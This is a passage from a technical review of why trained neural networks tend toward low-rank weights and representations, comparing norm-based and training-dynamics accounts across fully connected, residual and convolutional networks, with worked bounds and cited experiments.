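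Each step multiplies the weight matrix by (1 − 2ηλ) and adds a multiple of a batch gradient. After n steps, the matrix is the sum of two parts. One is the old matrix times (1 − 2ηλ)^n, which fades away, and the other is a sum of n batch gradients, with rank at most nB. If the size of the matrix settles down, it ends up within a relative error ε of a matrix with rank at most

B ln(2/ε) / (2ηλ).

Smaller batches, larger steps and a stronger penalty all lower this limit, and if λ is zero there is no limit. The limit does not depend on the depth, the data or the starting point. This mechanism therefore differs from the Schatten cost, under which depth creates the preference for low rank.

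The limit is often too high to be useful. Galanti and colleagues compared it with the measured rank in a network of width 10,000, trained with B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. For an error of 10% the formula gives a rank of about 11,200, more than the width allows. For an error of 50% it gives 5,200. *Neural Rank Collapse* also objects that a bound based on batch size alone becomes trivial once batches are large.

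The experiments support the direction of the effect better than its size. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, changing one setting at a time, and measured rank by counting the singular values above a thousandth of the largest. The average rank fell with smaller batches, larger steps and stronger weight decay, and weight decay was necessary for the effect. But every run lasted 500 epochs, so a run with batches of 4 took 32 times as many steps as one with batches of 128. Because the penalty acts once per step, some of the apparent effect of batch size could come from the extra steps.

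### Two data points that keep rank 2

The growth law for singular values holds in linear networks. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, showed that the bias toward low rank can disappear with a single ReLU layer. They studied networks with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, trained with squared error and no penalty. The data were two input vectors of length 1, strictly between 90 and 180 degrees apart, and two target vectors of length 1 that are not multiples of each other.

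A network whose first-layer matrix has rank 1 can always fit the data perfectly. The incoming weights of its two neurons point in opposite directions, so each neuron is active for one input and off for the other, and the second layer then produces the right targets. But if gradient descent with infinitely small steps starts from small weights and reaches a perfect fit, the first-layer matrix has rank 2.

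The reason is clearest when each neuron starts active for a different input. A neuron's incoming weights move only along inputs for which it is active, so one neuron's weights turn towards the first input and the other's towards the second. Since the inputs are less than 180 degrees apart, the two sets of weights never point in opposite directions.

The final matrix is not close to rank 1 either. Timor and colleagues proved that its two rows end up with similar lengths and clearly different directions, with a probability that depends on the angle between the inputs. For inputs 120 degrees apart, this probability is at least 22%, and their experiment suggested that it is much higher.

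This counts against the idea that gradient descent always favours low rank, but it is consistent with the norm account. Among networks that fit these data with one neuron per input, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights gives each neuron the input itself as incoming weights and the target as outgoing weights. Its sum is 4. If the incoming weights point in opposite directions, they have to be longer, and for inputs 120 degrees apart the smallest possible sum is 4.62. So at depth 2 the minimum-norm solution does not have rank 1 either, and the two accounts agree on this problem.

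Timor and colleagues also proved results showing a bias toward low rank in deep ReLU networks, all of which rely on small weights. If training with squared error ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and the network is deep enough, then in an average layer the largest singular value accounts for nearly all the size of the weight matrix. They know of no proof that training with squared error finds that fit without a penalty, so they apply the result to training with one.

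### How cross-entropy brings back the smallest weights

For classifiers, the norm account does not need an explicit penalty. The usual loss, cross-entropy (the logistic loss when there are two classes), falls as the score of the correct class rises above the others, and it reaches zero only when the gap is infinite. Once an L-layer ReLU network without biases classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights multiplies the scores by 2^L and lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and the remaining question is which direction they grow in.

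According to Timor and colleagues, Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) showed that under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the direction of the weights θ tends to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing ‖θ‖² while keeping every example's margin, the gap between its correct and incorrect scores, at 1 or more. Training therefore leads to a minimum-norm problem even without a weight penalty. In linear networks with one output, this results in weight matrices of rank 1 in every layer. In sufficiently deep ReLU networks with two classes, the best solution of the problem has layers of nearly rank 1.

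A stationary point need not be the best solution, though, or even a local optimum. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) describes a model of a 16-class classifier in which the symmetric arrangement known as neural collapse spreads the classes over 15 dimensions and has a larger margin for its weight size than the low-rank alternative. Training still often ended at the low-rank alternative. As depth grew, the effective rank of the scores fell from 15 towards 4, the lowest rank that a continuously falling loss allows in this model. At depth 3, larger starting weights gave a higher final rank. Both findings fit the training account better, since the minimum-norm problem does not depend on the size of the starting weights.

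Speed is a further difficulty. The theorem describes the limit of endless training, and Galanti and colleagues found no low-rank bias in networks that they trained with cross-entropy but without weight decay. (ResNet-18 has normalisation layers, so the theorem does not cover it directly.)

### What the theorems about norms leave standing

Defenders of the norm account can also answer Razin and Cohen, whose theorem concerns squared error with no penalty, a case the norm account does not cover. A weaker reply is that above depth 2 the representation cost is in general not a norm, as Ongie and Parhi proved, so showing that no norm explains training does not by itself refute the account. It is weaker because the theorem also covers quasi-norms, including every Schatten quasi-norm, and all of them grow without limit on Razin and Cohen's example.

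With a weight penalty, some properties that seem to come from the training path follow from the stationary points alone. At a stationary point, the gradients of the data loss and the penalty cancel, so each weight matrix equals −1/(2λ) times the gradient of the data loss with respect to that matrix. In a fully connected layer, the rank of the weights therefore cannot exceed the number of training examples. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* proves that at these points the weights align with the gradients, the layers have equal norms and the matrices have low rank. Earlier work had derived these properties from the path of gradient descent, but they hold at any stationary point that training reaches, even if it is not the global minimum.

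### Rank that falls after the data are fitted

The accounts also differ on timing. Growth from small weights raises the rank in stages until the network fits the data, while a penalty can go on lowering it long afterwards. In 2026, Tan and colleagues extended their analysis of this late fall to ReLU networks trained with a penalty. Once the set of neurons active for each training example stops changing, a ReLU network acts on those examples as a linear one, so their estimate that the network fits the data quickly and loses rank slowly can apply. They did not prove that these sets stop changing.

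They also explain that the output layer of a small ReLU network can fit the data first because the gradient can shrink as it passes back through the later layers to the earliest weights. On their test task, addition modulo 113, weight decay between 0.6 and 1.0 led to grokking. Yunis's (2026) thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also connects grokking to how singular values change during training, and its experiments extend to image, speech and language models.

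If the penalty is responsible, we would expect the rank to fall late. But noise could also cause a late fall, since Wang and Jacot's jumps also come after the network has settled near a minimum. Telling the two causes apart requires removing the noise and keeping the penalty.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The studies so far each vary only some of the relevant settings. Arora and colleagues changed depth and initial scale with λ at zero. Galanti and colleagues, in their main experiments, changed batch size, step size and weight decay one at a time in a single architecture. A decisive experiment would vary the penalty, initial scale, batch size and depth independently, on data whose true rank is known. Squared error would be a better loss than cross-entropy, which introduces a minimum-norm problem even when λ is zero.

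| What changes | Norm account predicts | Training account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, from zero to a small λ | Low rank appears only with the penalty | Low rank appears without it if weights start small |
| Initial scale, with a penalty | No change in the final rank | Smaller weights give lower rank |
| Batch size, with a penalty | No change in the final rank | Smaller batches give lower rank |
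| Depth | Deeper networks have lower rank | Deeper networks have lower rank |

Depth is the only setting on which both accounts make the same prediction, so varying it alone cannot decide between them. Varying it together with the other settings can help, for example by showing whether the effect of initial scale disappears in deep networks once there is a penalty.

To be comparable, runs with different batch sizes need the same number of steps, not the same number of epochs. They also need to last much longer than 1/(2ηλ) steps, the time the penalty takes to shrink an unused weight to about a third of its size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 10,000 steps. Deep networks that start from small weights should train without a penalty until they fit the data, or their weights will get stuck near zero.

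Changing λ also changes the path that training takes. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected ReLU network by gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.02. The largest curvature of the loss normally rises until it settles near 2 divided by the step size, here 100. With a weight decay of 0.02 it settled near 80, although simple theory predicts a shift of only 0.02. A stronger penalty can therefore lead training to flatter regions as well as smaller weights, so an experimenter would have to record the curvature and repeat some runs with a smaller step size.

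The best way to tell the two accounts apart is to compare the final penalised loss and rank of runs with the same data, depth and λ that end at different ranks. If training reaches the solutions with the lowest penalised loss from most starting weights and batch sizes, the norm account explains the rank. If small starting weights reliably lead to a low rank, while larger ones lead to a higher rank and a lower penalised loss, then the path of training, not the penalty, determined the low rank.

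## Whether very deep networks find the right dimension or one too low

Training could end with the wrong number of dimensions even if it always reached the smallest-weight solution. Unlike a linear network, a ReLU network can always fit its training set by reducing each input to a single number, and at great depth this takes close to the smallest weight norm of any fit. If the norm account is right, very deep networks should therefore discard dimensions that the task needs.

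### Fitting any data through one number

Suppose a network has to learn the function that returns every point of the unit square unchanged. This function has true rank 2. The training examples are the four corners, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

A rank-1 network can first compute t = x_1 + 2x_2, which equals 0, 1, 2 and 3 at these corners. The last two layers then map t to a bent path that passes through each corner at its value of t. The network fits all four examples, but it sends (0, 0.5) to (1, 0) because t = 1 at both points.

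We can calculate the rank-1 fit's penalty, leaving out the biases. The path starts with slope (1, 0), and its slope changes by (−2, 1) at t = 1 and by (2, −1) at t = 2. The starting slope and the two changes take one neuron each, and their lengths are 1, √5 and √5. Multiplying the sum of these lengths by √5, the length of the weight vector that produces t, gives V ≈ 12.2. If the L layers split the penalty equally, the total is L·V^{2/L}, by the same inequality of means as in linear networks. The identity function has to copy two numbers through every layer, so its penalty is 2L. From depth 8 onwards, the rank-1 fit has the smaller penalty.

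Jacot used the same construction for arbitrary data. The resulting penalty is at most L + C_N, where C_N depends on the N training examples but not on the depth. The global minimum of the penalised loss cannot have a larger penalty, because the rank-1 fit has no training error. Depth is needed only to keep the penalty of such a fit small. *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (2026) proves that one hidden layer with a rank-1 weight matrix can fit any finite dataset if the output matrix is unrestricted.

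### How close the cheapest network is to rank 1

At any input, let s_1 and s_2 be the two largest singular values of the network's Jacobian. The linear formula, applied to the Jacobian as before, gives s_1^{2/L} + s_2^{2/L} ≤ 1 + C_N/L. Since s_2 is at most s_1, it follows that

s_2 ≤ ((1 + C_N/L)/2)^{L/2}.

For large L the bound shrinks like 2^{−L/2}. In the four-corner example it is 12.2/2^{L/2}, while the identity has s_2 = 1 everywhere.

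| Depth | Penalty of the rank-1 fit | Penalty of the identity | Upper bound on s_2 in the cheapest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.6 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 16.5 | 20 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 25.7 | 40 | 0.012 |
| 40 | 45.3 | 80 | 0.00001 |

At depth 20, the network with the smallest penalty for these examples can barely vary its output in a second direction anywhere in the square. The L^{−1/4} bound for networks whose penalty is at most L plus a constant also implies that its hidden features are close to a single direction in at least one layer.

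Timor and colleagues bound how far, on average, the weight matrices of deep smallest-weight networks can be from rank 1. Suppose a network of depth L_0 fits the data and the squared entries of each of its weight matrices sum to at most B². For each layer of the smallest-weight fit at a greater depth L, consider the ratio of the largest singular value to the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. This ratio is 1 only for a matrix of rank 1. Its average over the layers is at least B^{−L_0/L}. With B = 3 and L_0 = 3, the average is at least 0.72 at depth 10 and 0.97 at depth 100.

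The proof extends the shallow network with single-neuron layers that copy its output, then rescales all the layers. This gives a deep network whose layers each have Frobenius norm B^{L_0/L}. The layers of the smallest-weight network also have equal Frobenius norms, which can be at most B^{L_0/L}. The theorem also assumes that some input of length at most 1 has an output of length at least 1. The product of the layers' largest singular values must then be at least 1, so their average is at least 1, and dividing by B^{L_0/L} gives the bound.

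The theorem covers only functions whose output is a single non-negative number, so it does not show that deep networks underestimate the rank. Such a function has bottleneck rank at most 1, so the task requires copying layers of nearly rank 1. (The version for two classes has a weaker limit, 0.71, because a ReLU network without biases needs two neurons to copy a number that can be positive or negative.) Underestimating the rank is a risk only with several outputs, where Jacot's bound on s_2 applies.

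### The travelling salesman bound

Jacot answers his own objection by arguing that a rank-1 fit becomes steeper as the number of training examples, N, grows, and that steep functions have a larger penalty. A rank-1 fit has the form f(x) = h(g(x)), where g(x) is a single number. On the straight line between the training inputs with the smallest and largest values of g, g takes every value in between, including its value at every other training input. The output f(x) must therefore pass through all N training outputs along that line.

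The distance the output covers is at least the length of the shortest path through all N outputs, which is the travelling salesman problem. The walk itself is no longer than the largest distance between two inputs. Somewhere along it, the slope of f is at least the first length divided by the second, and the linear formula turns this into a bound on the penalty:

R(f; L) ≥ L · (shortest path through the outputs / largest distance between inputs)^{2/L}.

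If N outputs are spread over k dimensions, neighbouring ones are about N^{−1/k} apart, so a path with N steps of that size has a length of about N^{1−1/k}. Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley proved this growth rate for random points in 1959. As an example with regularly spaced points, a path through all 144 points of a 12 by 12 grid in the unit square has 143 steps of length at least 1/11, so it is at least 13 long.

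### How many examples make the true rank cheaper

Jacot's theorem therefore gives a penalty per layer of at least c·N^{(2/L)(1−1/k)} for every rank-1 fit, with high probability over random training inputs. The constant c does not depend on N. The true function fits the data too, and its penalty per layer is at most k + C/L, where C does not depend on N either. The true function is cheaper than every rank-1 fit if

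N > ((k + C/L)/c)^{kL/(2k−2)}.

For k = 2, the exponent is L. With c = 1 and C = 0 for illustration, the condition becomes N > 2^L, which requires about 1,000 examples at depth 10 and a million at depth 20. For k = 4, the same constants give about 10,000 and 107 million examples at those depths.

These constants are realistic for the identity on the unit square, where C is exactly 0. The grid argument gives a threshold of about 2,000 points for depth 10 and 2.1 million for depth 20, twice the illustrative values. The depth at which rank 1 might have the smaller weight penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, from about 20 for a million examples to about 30 for a billion.

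Jacot expects a window of depths in which the network recovers the true rank. Shallower networks may have too high a rank, and deeper ones too low a rank. But the upper edge of the window is uncertain, because the condition on N is sufficient but may be far from necessary. We can get a bound from the other side with a path that sweeps the grid column by column. At depth 20, with a 12 by 12 grid, this path has a penalty of 39.9, compared with 40 for the identity. So at this depth, a rank-1 fit has a lower penalty than the identity for 144 points and a higher one for 2.1 million, but we can't determine from these bounds which is lower for the cases in between.

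The bound also depends on the Jacobian rank of the true function, so it does not grow with the number of examples when that function returns every point of a circle unchanged. The outputs then lie on a curve of length 2π, which a path can follow however many points there are. A rank-1 fit still has a large weight penalty, because it must be steep somewhere. As we saw earlier, g must give some pair of opposite points on the circle the same value. The fit then sends both to the same output, which is at least a distance of 1 from one of them. With N evenly spaced examples, a training point lies within π/N of that one, and the fit returns the training point unchanged. The slope between the two is therefore at least N/π − 1. At depth 10, about 105 examples are enough for copying both coordinates to have a smaller penalty than any rank-1 fit.

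### What training finds

Jacot never saw gradient descent settle on a function that fitted the data with too low a rank, even in very deep networks. In his sweep over depth, the networks went from rank 2 straight to the all-zero solution, skipping rank 1. The depth-13 network trained on 500 examples kept about four dimensions, although with a true rank of 4 and that many examples, the illustrative condition guarantees that the true function has a smaller weight penalty than a rank-1 fit only up to depth 6.

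*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) also reports that networks of several architectures, trained on real regression data with low-rank outputs, learned the intrinsic dimension of those outputs, but only with weight decay. This agrees with the norm account, though the outputs have low rank in the ordinary matrix sense. The last weight matrix must have at least that rank to fit them, but the earlier layers need not.

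*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that when a deep ReLU network trained from small weights first moves away from the all-zero point, nearly all its layers have approximately rank 1, apart from a few near the input. It conjectures that the bottleneck rank then rises step by step, as the rank does in linear networks. A linear network stops at the first rank that fits the data, but a ReLU network could in principle fit everything while staying at rank 1. The conjecture therefore explains the absence of rank-1 fits only if training adds a dimension more readily than it keeps making the function steeper, and nobody has proved that it does.

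### Too costly or too narrow

Jacot gives two possible reasons why gradient descent avoids rank-1 fits. The first is that, with enough examples for the depth, some function of the true rank has a smaller penalty than any rank-1 fit. This reason fits the norm account, but it works only if training finds the solution with the smallest penalty and the network is not too deep.

The second reason is that rank-1 fits are narrow minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply, so gradient descent can settle there only with a very small step size. The size of the neural tangent kernel again measures this narrowness, and it is normally proportional to L.

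Each layer's contribution to the kernel is the product of two factors, the squared size of its input features and the squared sensitivity of the network's output to that layer. In a rank-1 fit both factors tend to be large. Let S be the slope N^{1−1/k} from the travelling salesman argument, and let the total penalty be L + q. Consider a copying layer in the middle, and suppose that the layers before it can enlarge a number by a factor E at most and the layers after it by a factor F. The penalty limits the product EF to about e^{q/2}. The outputs lie along a path of length at least S, so the single number in the middle has to range over at least S/F. The whole function has slope S somewhere, so the later layers have a slope of at least S/E there. The product of the squares is at least S⁴/(EF)², and summing over the layers gives Jacot's bound on the kernel at some input:

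kernel ≥ constant · L · e^{−q} · N^{4−4/k}.

For k = 2 this is L·N²·e^{−q}, up to a constant. The rank-1 fit with the lowest conceivable weight penalty has q close to ln N, so its kernel would be about N times the normal size, and gradient descent would need a step size about N times smaller. With a thousand examples, few people would choose such a small step.

The argument does not require training to find the global minimum, and it applies at any large enough depth. But if q exceeds 2 ln N, the bound no longer exceeds the normal size, so it excludes nothing. Jacot's proof also requires a depth that grows roughly as N² or faster, which is about 250,000 layers for 500 examples. The cost argument requires a depth below log_2 N when k = 2, or about 9 layers for the same data. Neither theorem covers the depths in between, which include nearly every deep network in use.

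The path that sweeps the 12 by 12 grid is in this middle range, with q = 19.9 and 2 ln N = 9.9, so the theorem gives no result for it, but we can calculate its kernel directly. Averaged over the 144 examples, each copying layer contributes about 65 times as much to the kernel as a layer of the identity does, and the two layers that bend the path contribute far more. The rank-1 fit and the identity have almost the same penalty at depth 20, but only the identity is stable at an ordinary step size, because the rank-1 minimum is too narrow. So in this example training favours the identity for a reason that the penalty doesn't capture.

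Flatness does not rule out every steep function, though. In Jacot's theorem, the kernel is large at some input in the region, not necessarily a training example, while the step size limits the curvature only on the training set. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) analyses flat minima of two-layer networks with many inputs, where each neuron can be active for so few examples that its steepness hardly affects the training loss. The paper's upper bound on the squared error for n examples with d inputs shrinks only as n^{−(d+3)/(2d²+6d+3)}. With ten inputs, halving the bound takes about a million times as much data, while solutions with small weights do exponentially better.

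### Ranks in between and ranks too high

Both of Jacot's arguments concern rank 1. He left open why gradient descent avoids fits whose rank lies between 1 and the true rank, such as a rank-2 fit to a rank-3 function. The travelling salesman argument does not extend to these ranks, because the points of a plane have no single order in which a walk must visit them. A surface can also reach N scattered points through long, thin strips whose total area is as small as we like. One singular value of the Jacobian is then very large and the other very small, so their product can stay moderate, and the lower bound on the regularity term depends only on that product.

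Older methods normally produce ranks that are too high, as Jacot's networks often did in his sweep over depth. He analysed kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. If the outputs contain noise, its Jacobian has the highest rank the input and output dimensions allow at almost every input. On a task with 50 input and 50 output dimensions and a true rank of 4, that rank is 50.

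An estimate that is too high does less harm than one that is too low, because the extra directions can be weak. The function (x_1, 0.001x_2) has rank 2 but differs from the rank-1 function (x_1, 0) by at most 0.001 on the unit square. A rank-1 function needs a long path to approximate a function whose output fills the square. To come within 0.01 of every point, the path must be about 50 long, because a path of length ℓ covers an area of only about 0.02ℓ to that accuracy. To come within 0.001, it must be about 500 long.

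### Learning a rotation symmetry

Jacot also describes rank in terms of symmetry. If a group of transformations of the input leaves a function's output unchanged, the output depends only on which set of equivalent inputs the input belongs to. The function's bottleneck rank is then at most the number of dimensions needed to label those sets. A network misses some of the symmetries if its rank is too high, and treats inputs as equivalent when they are not if its rank is too low.

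His experiment in which a network predicted the training loss of a simpler model tests this idea. Call the two numbers that determine that loss a, the squared component of the model's vector v along the fixed direction w, and b, the squared distance of v from the axis through w. If w has length 1 and there is no noise, the loss is

(a + b)² − 2a + 1.

Under gradient descent with very small steps, a changes at the rate −8(a + b − 1)a and b at the rate −8(a + b)b. The loss and both rates depend on v only through a and b, so the starting values of a and b determine the whole loss curve. Rotating v about w changes neither a nor b, which is why the true rank is only 2.

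With λ = 0.0002, the depth-25 network that Jacot trained on this task kept two dimensions and discarded the rotation. It need not have stored a and b themselves, because any two numbers that determine a and b would work equally well.

This is the clearest case in which a very deep network found the right dimension. At depth 25, the illustrative condition requires about 34 million examples for the true rank to have a lower penalised loss than rank 1. With fewer, this argument does not guarantee the result, and the network may have kept two dimensions because the rank-1 fits were too narrow or because training reached a rank-2 local minimum first. Repeating the run with a fixed number of examples, a much smaller step size and a starting point at a rank-1 fit would help separate these explanations. If the network stayed at rank 1 and had a lower penalised loss than the rank-2 network, the penalty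 alone would not account for the correct answer.

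## Residual, convolutional and normalised networks

The results so far on depth and bottleneck rank concern plain fully connected networks, in which each layer needs weights to pass on its input. Few modern networks have that design. Image and language models have skip connections, many image models reuse the same weights at every position, and most large models rescale the signal between layers. Each of these features changes what the weight penalty measures.

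### Skip connections and embedding matrices

A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks that each map an input x to x + g(x). The direct path for x is called a skip connection. If all the weights in g are zero, the block returns x unchanged, however many dimensions x has. In fully connected networks, the preference for low rank comes from the weights needed to copy each dimension from layer to layer. A residual block doesn't need these weights, so even the identity function, which has the highest possible bottleneck rank, seems to incur no weight penalty.

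Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, points out that real residual networks also have an embedding matrix W_e, which maps the input into the network, and an unembedding matrix W_u, which maps the result to the output. Neither matrix has a skip connection, so every dimension the network uses must pass through the weights of both.

He first worked out the cost for linear networks whose blocks each contain two weight matrices, as the feed-forward blocks of language models do. The cost is

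½‖W_u‖² + ½‖W_e‖² + (λ/2) · (sum of the squared weights in the blocks).

Here λ weighs the blocks against the embeddings, and λ = 1 treats all weights alike.

Suppose the whole network has to stretch one direction by σ. The embedding and unembedding matrices stretch it by a and b, and the blocks together stretch it by e^α, so σ = a·b·e^α. The embeddings cost ½(a² + b²), which is at least ab = σe^{−α}. A block with weights u and v stretches the direction by 1 + uv and costs at least λuv. With very many blocks, a total stretch of e^α therefore costs λα. The cost of the direction is the smallest value of

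σe^{−α} + λα.

If σ is at most λ, the best choice is α = 0, and the cost is σ. If σ is larger, the best choice is α = log(σ/λ), and the cost is λ(1 + log(σ/λ)). Boix-Adsera proved that no arrangement does better than treating each singular value separately in this way.

For large λ, the penalty on a matrix is therefore the sum of its singular values, the nuclear norm. For small λ, each nonzero singular value adds roughly λ log(1/λ) to the penalty, whatever its size, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the rank. The table compares a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 to one with singular values 2 and 0.

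| λ | Cost of (1, 1) | Cost of (2, 0) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.69 | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.112 | 0.063 | 1.78 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000296 | 0.0000155 | 1.91 |

The ratio would be 1 under the nuclear norm and 2 if only the rank counted. With the same penalty on all weights (λ = 1), the preference for low rank is weak.

We can compare this with a fully connected linear network of depth L. For moderate singular values, half its sum of squared weights is about L/2 + log σ per direction. In the residual network, the cost divided by λ is 1 + log(1/λ) + log σ. The two match when L = 2 + 2 log(1/λ). So a residual network with infinitely many blocks and λ = 0.01 trades rank against steepness like a fully connected network of depth 11, and matching depth 25 takes a λ of about 0.00001. Multiplying the outputs by 100 has the same effect on this trade-off as dividing λ by 100.

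The formula also predicts, surprisingly, that weakening the penalty on the blocks while keeping the penalty on the embeddings fixed strengthens the preference for low rank. Boix-Adsera reports no experiments, so this prediction is untested.

### One matrix or two in each block

Some residual networks have only one weight matrix per block, which changes how the penalty scales with depth. To stretch a direction by e^α in total, each of L blocks needs to add about α/L. With one matrix, the weight is α/L and its square is α²/L², so the sum over all blocks is α²/L, which vanishes as L grows. With two matrices, each weight is √(α/L), so the squares in one block add up to 2α/L and the sum over all blocks stays at 2α. Boix-Adsera therefore multiplies the penalty on one-matrix blocks by L, so that the limit is not trivial. The penalty for a direction is then the minimum of σe^{−α} + λα² over α.

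In practice people rarely add that factor. For a direction with σ = 1 and 100 layers or blocks, half the sum of squared weights is 50 in a fully connected linear network, 1 in a residual network with two-matrix blocks, and about 0.09 with one-matrix blocks. With skip connections, a dimension still adds to the weight penalty, but it adds much less, and the amount no longer grows with depth.

### The result for ReLU residual networks

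Boix-Adsera proved a counterpart of Jacot's theorem for residual networks with ReLUs, in which the number of blocks goes to infinity first and then λ goes to zero. When each block has two matrices, the cost divided by λ log(1/λ) ends up between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank of the function. When each block has one matrix, the same bounds hold for the cost divided by λ log²(1/λ).

The upper bound again comes from building a network. The embedding shrinks the input by a factor √λ. The first blocks reduce it to k numbers, a long middle section multiplies these numbers by 1/λ, and the last blocks compute the output. Copying the k numbers adds nothing to the weight penalty, but amplifying them adds kλ log(1/λ), which becomes the largest term. The lower bound comes from applying the linear formula to the Jacobian at a single input, as in Jacot's proof.

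Convergence is slow because log(1/λ) plays the role that depth plays in a fully connected network. At λ = 0.01 it is only 4.6, so an extra dimension can easily add less to the penalty than a steeper or more curved function would. The order of the two limits also matters. In a linear network with a fixed number of blocks L, a small enough λ makes the blocks amplify so strongly that the skip connections have little effect. The penalty then approaches that of a fully connected network with 2L + 2 matrices.

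### Leaky skip connections

Each skip connection in a leaky residual network passes on only part of its input, and the weights must replace the rest. In *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, Jacot and Kaiser (2024) control the leak with an effective depth, L̃. With L̃ = 10 and 50 equal blocks, each skip connection keeps 80% of the signal. At L̃ = 0 the network is an ordinary ResNet, and for large L̃ it behaves like a fully connected network.

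Their measure of dimension is the "cost of identity" of a layer's features on all the training examples. It is the smallest sum of squared entries of a matrix that recovers these features after a ReLU has been applied to them. If no feature is negative and there are no biases, it equals the rank of the features.

In a network with infinitely many blocks, the penalty contains L̃/2 times the cost of identity, 1/(2L̃) times the squared speed at which the features change from layer to layer, and a cross term that does not depend on that speed. When L̃ is large, the cost-of-identity term dominates, so the path with the lowest penalty goes quickly from the input to a low-dimensional representation, changes slowly there, and goes quickly to the output at the end. Jacot and Kaiser proved that the speed at each layer is roughly L̃ times the square root of the amount by which that layer's cost of identity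 exceeds the minimum.

They trained such networks on a random function that maps 20 inputs to 20 outputs through 5 intermediate numbers, and the middle layers kept 5 dimensions. Across their experiments, the number of dimensions kept could vary by one or two, probably because the penalised loss has local minima of different ranks, as it does for fully connected networks.

Jacot and Kaiser also proved that, without biases, an ordinary ResNet with outputs e^{L̃} times as large is equivalent to a leaky one of effective depth L̃. An effective depth of 10 therefore requires outputs about 22,000 times as large. The outputs of classifiers trained with cross-entropy do grow, but slowly, and an output of 20 instead of 1 corresponds to an effective depth of only about 3.

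### Circuit size in place of rank

In later work on ordinary residual networks, *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) replaces the rank and the sum of squares with a sum over the weights, in which the absolute value of each weight is multiplied by how strongly the output responds to it. If this sum is R, a heuristic calculation suggests that keeping only about R²/ε² of the connections, chosen at random, and rescaling them changes the output by about ε, so a network with a small R is close to one with few connections.

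Using a more complicated version of R, Jacot proved bounds in both directions between residual networks and circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Minimising R gives a circuit whose number of gates is at most the square of the smallest possible number, up to smaller factors. The result applies to functions for which the number of gates needed grows faster than 1/ε² as the error ε shrinks. The set of functions that circuits can approximate at a given rate of this kind is convex up to a constant factor, whereas the sum-of-squares cost of fully connected networks is not convex above depth 2.

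This theory of simplicity in residual networks does not apply to weight decay, because weight decay does not minimise R. Jacot also leaves open whether gradient descent could find a minimum of R.

### Convolutional networks and frequencies

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image. A layer usually holds several images, called channels. *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (Wen and Jacot, 2024) extended the bottleneck rank to these networks by describing each channel as a sum of waves of different frequencies. If the filter wraps around at the edges of the image, a convolution can strengthen or weaken each wave and combine channels, but it cannot change a wave's frequency. Copying a whole channel of 1,000 pixels takes 1,000 dimensions, while copying only its average brightness takes one.

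The convolutional bottleneck rank of a function is the smallest total, summed over all channels, of the frequencies the function has to keep at some intermediate stage. Without pooling, which averages neighbouring pixels, each frequency counts as 1. With pooling, each frequency counts as 1 divided by the square of the factor pooling multiplies it by, because the network's weights have to undo the shrinking.

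For example, a pooling step might replace each pixel in a row with three quarters of its value plus a quarter of the average over it and its two neighbours. A constant row is unchanged, so its frequency has a penalty factor of 1. A row that alternates between 1 and −1 shrinks to two thirds of its size, so its frequency has a penalty factor of 2.25. Pooling thus adds a preference for low frequencies to the preference for few dimensions.

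Wen and Jacot proved that at infinite depth, the minimum weight penalty per layer needed to represent a function is at most this rank. They also proved a lower bound based on the Jacobian and conjectured that the upper bound is exact. Their penalty counts a shared weight once for every position that uses it. Ordinary weight decay counts it only once, which divides the penalty for each frequency by the number of positions.

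The structure was easy to interpret in trained networks. One network of depth 9 was trained to predict four frames of a ball moving under gravity from the previous four. Its middle layers kept two pairs of waves of the lowest non-constant frequency, along with a constant that carried no information. The phase (shift) of the larger pair encoded the ball's position, and the difference in phase between the two pairs encoded its velocity. Position and velocity are enough to predict the path. A digit classifier kept six constant dimensions, enough to separate the ten classes.

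All these networks used filters as large as the image, with wrapped edges. Practical networks use small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels. Wen and Jacot expect a similar structure in these, but perhaps with a different kind of sparsity. They did not prove that gradient descent reaches solutions with a small enough penalty.

### Tests on image classifiers

Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, tested the theory on more ordinary image models. They first proved that in a linear convolutional network the weight penalty equals L times the Schatten quasi-norm cost, computed separately for each frequency and summed. From this they predicted that a network's sensitivity to each frequency would follow how common that frequency is in the training images, and more closely with greater depth or stronger weight decay.

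They trained several families of networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also trained on copies of the images with the low frequencies removed. To measure sensitivity, they computed how much the output changed when they added a small wave of each frequency to the input.

In plain ReLU networks with image-sized filters, all the predictions held. In VGG networks, a standard design with small filters and no skip connections, depth had a mixed effect. In ResNets, sensitivity still depended on the training images but showed no clear trend with depth. With stronger weight decay, their sensitivity shifted towards high frequencies instead of following the data. Godfrey and colleagues could not explain this.

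The lack of a depth effect is what we would expect if skip connections stop the weight penalty for each dimension from growing with depth. The reversed effect of weight decay does not follow from any of the theorems above. The test is also indirect, because a network can be insensitive to a frequency without having a lower rank.

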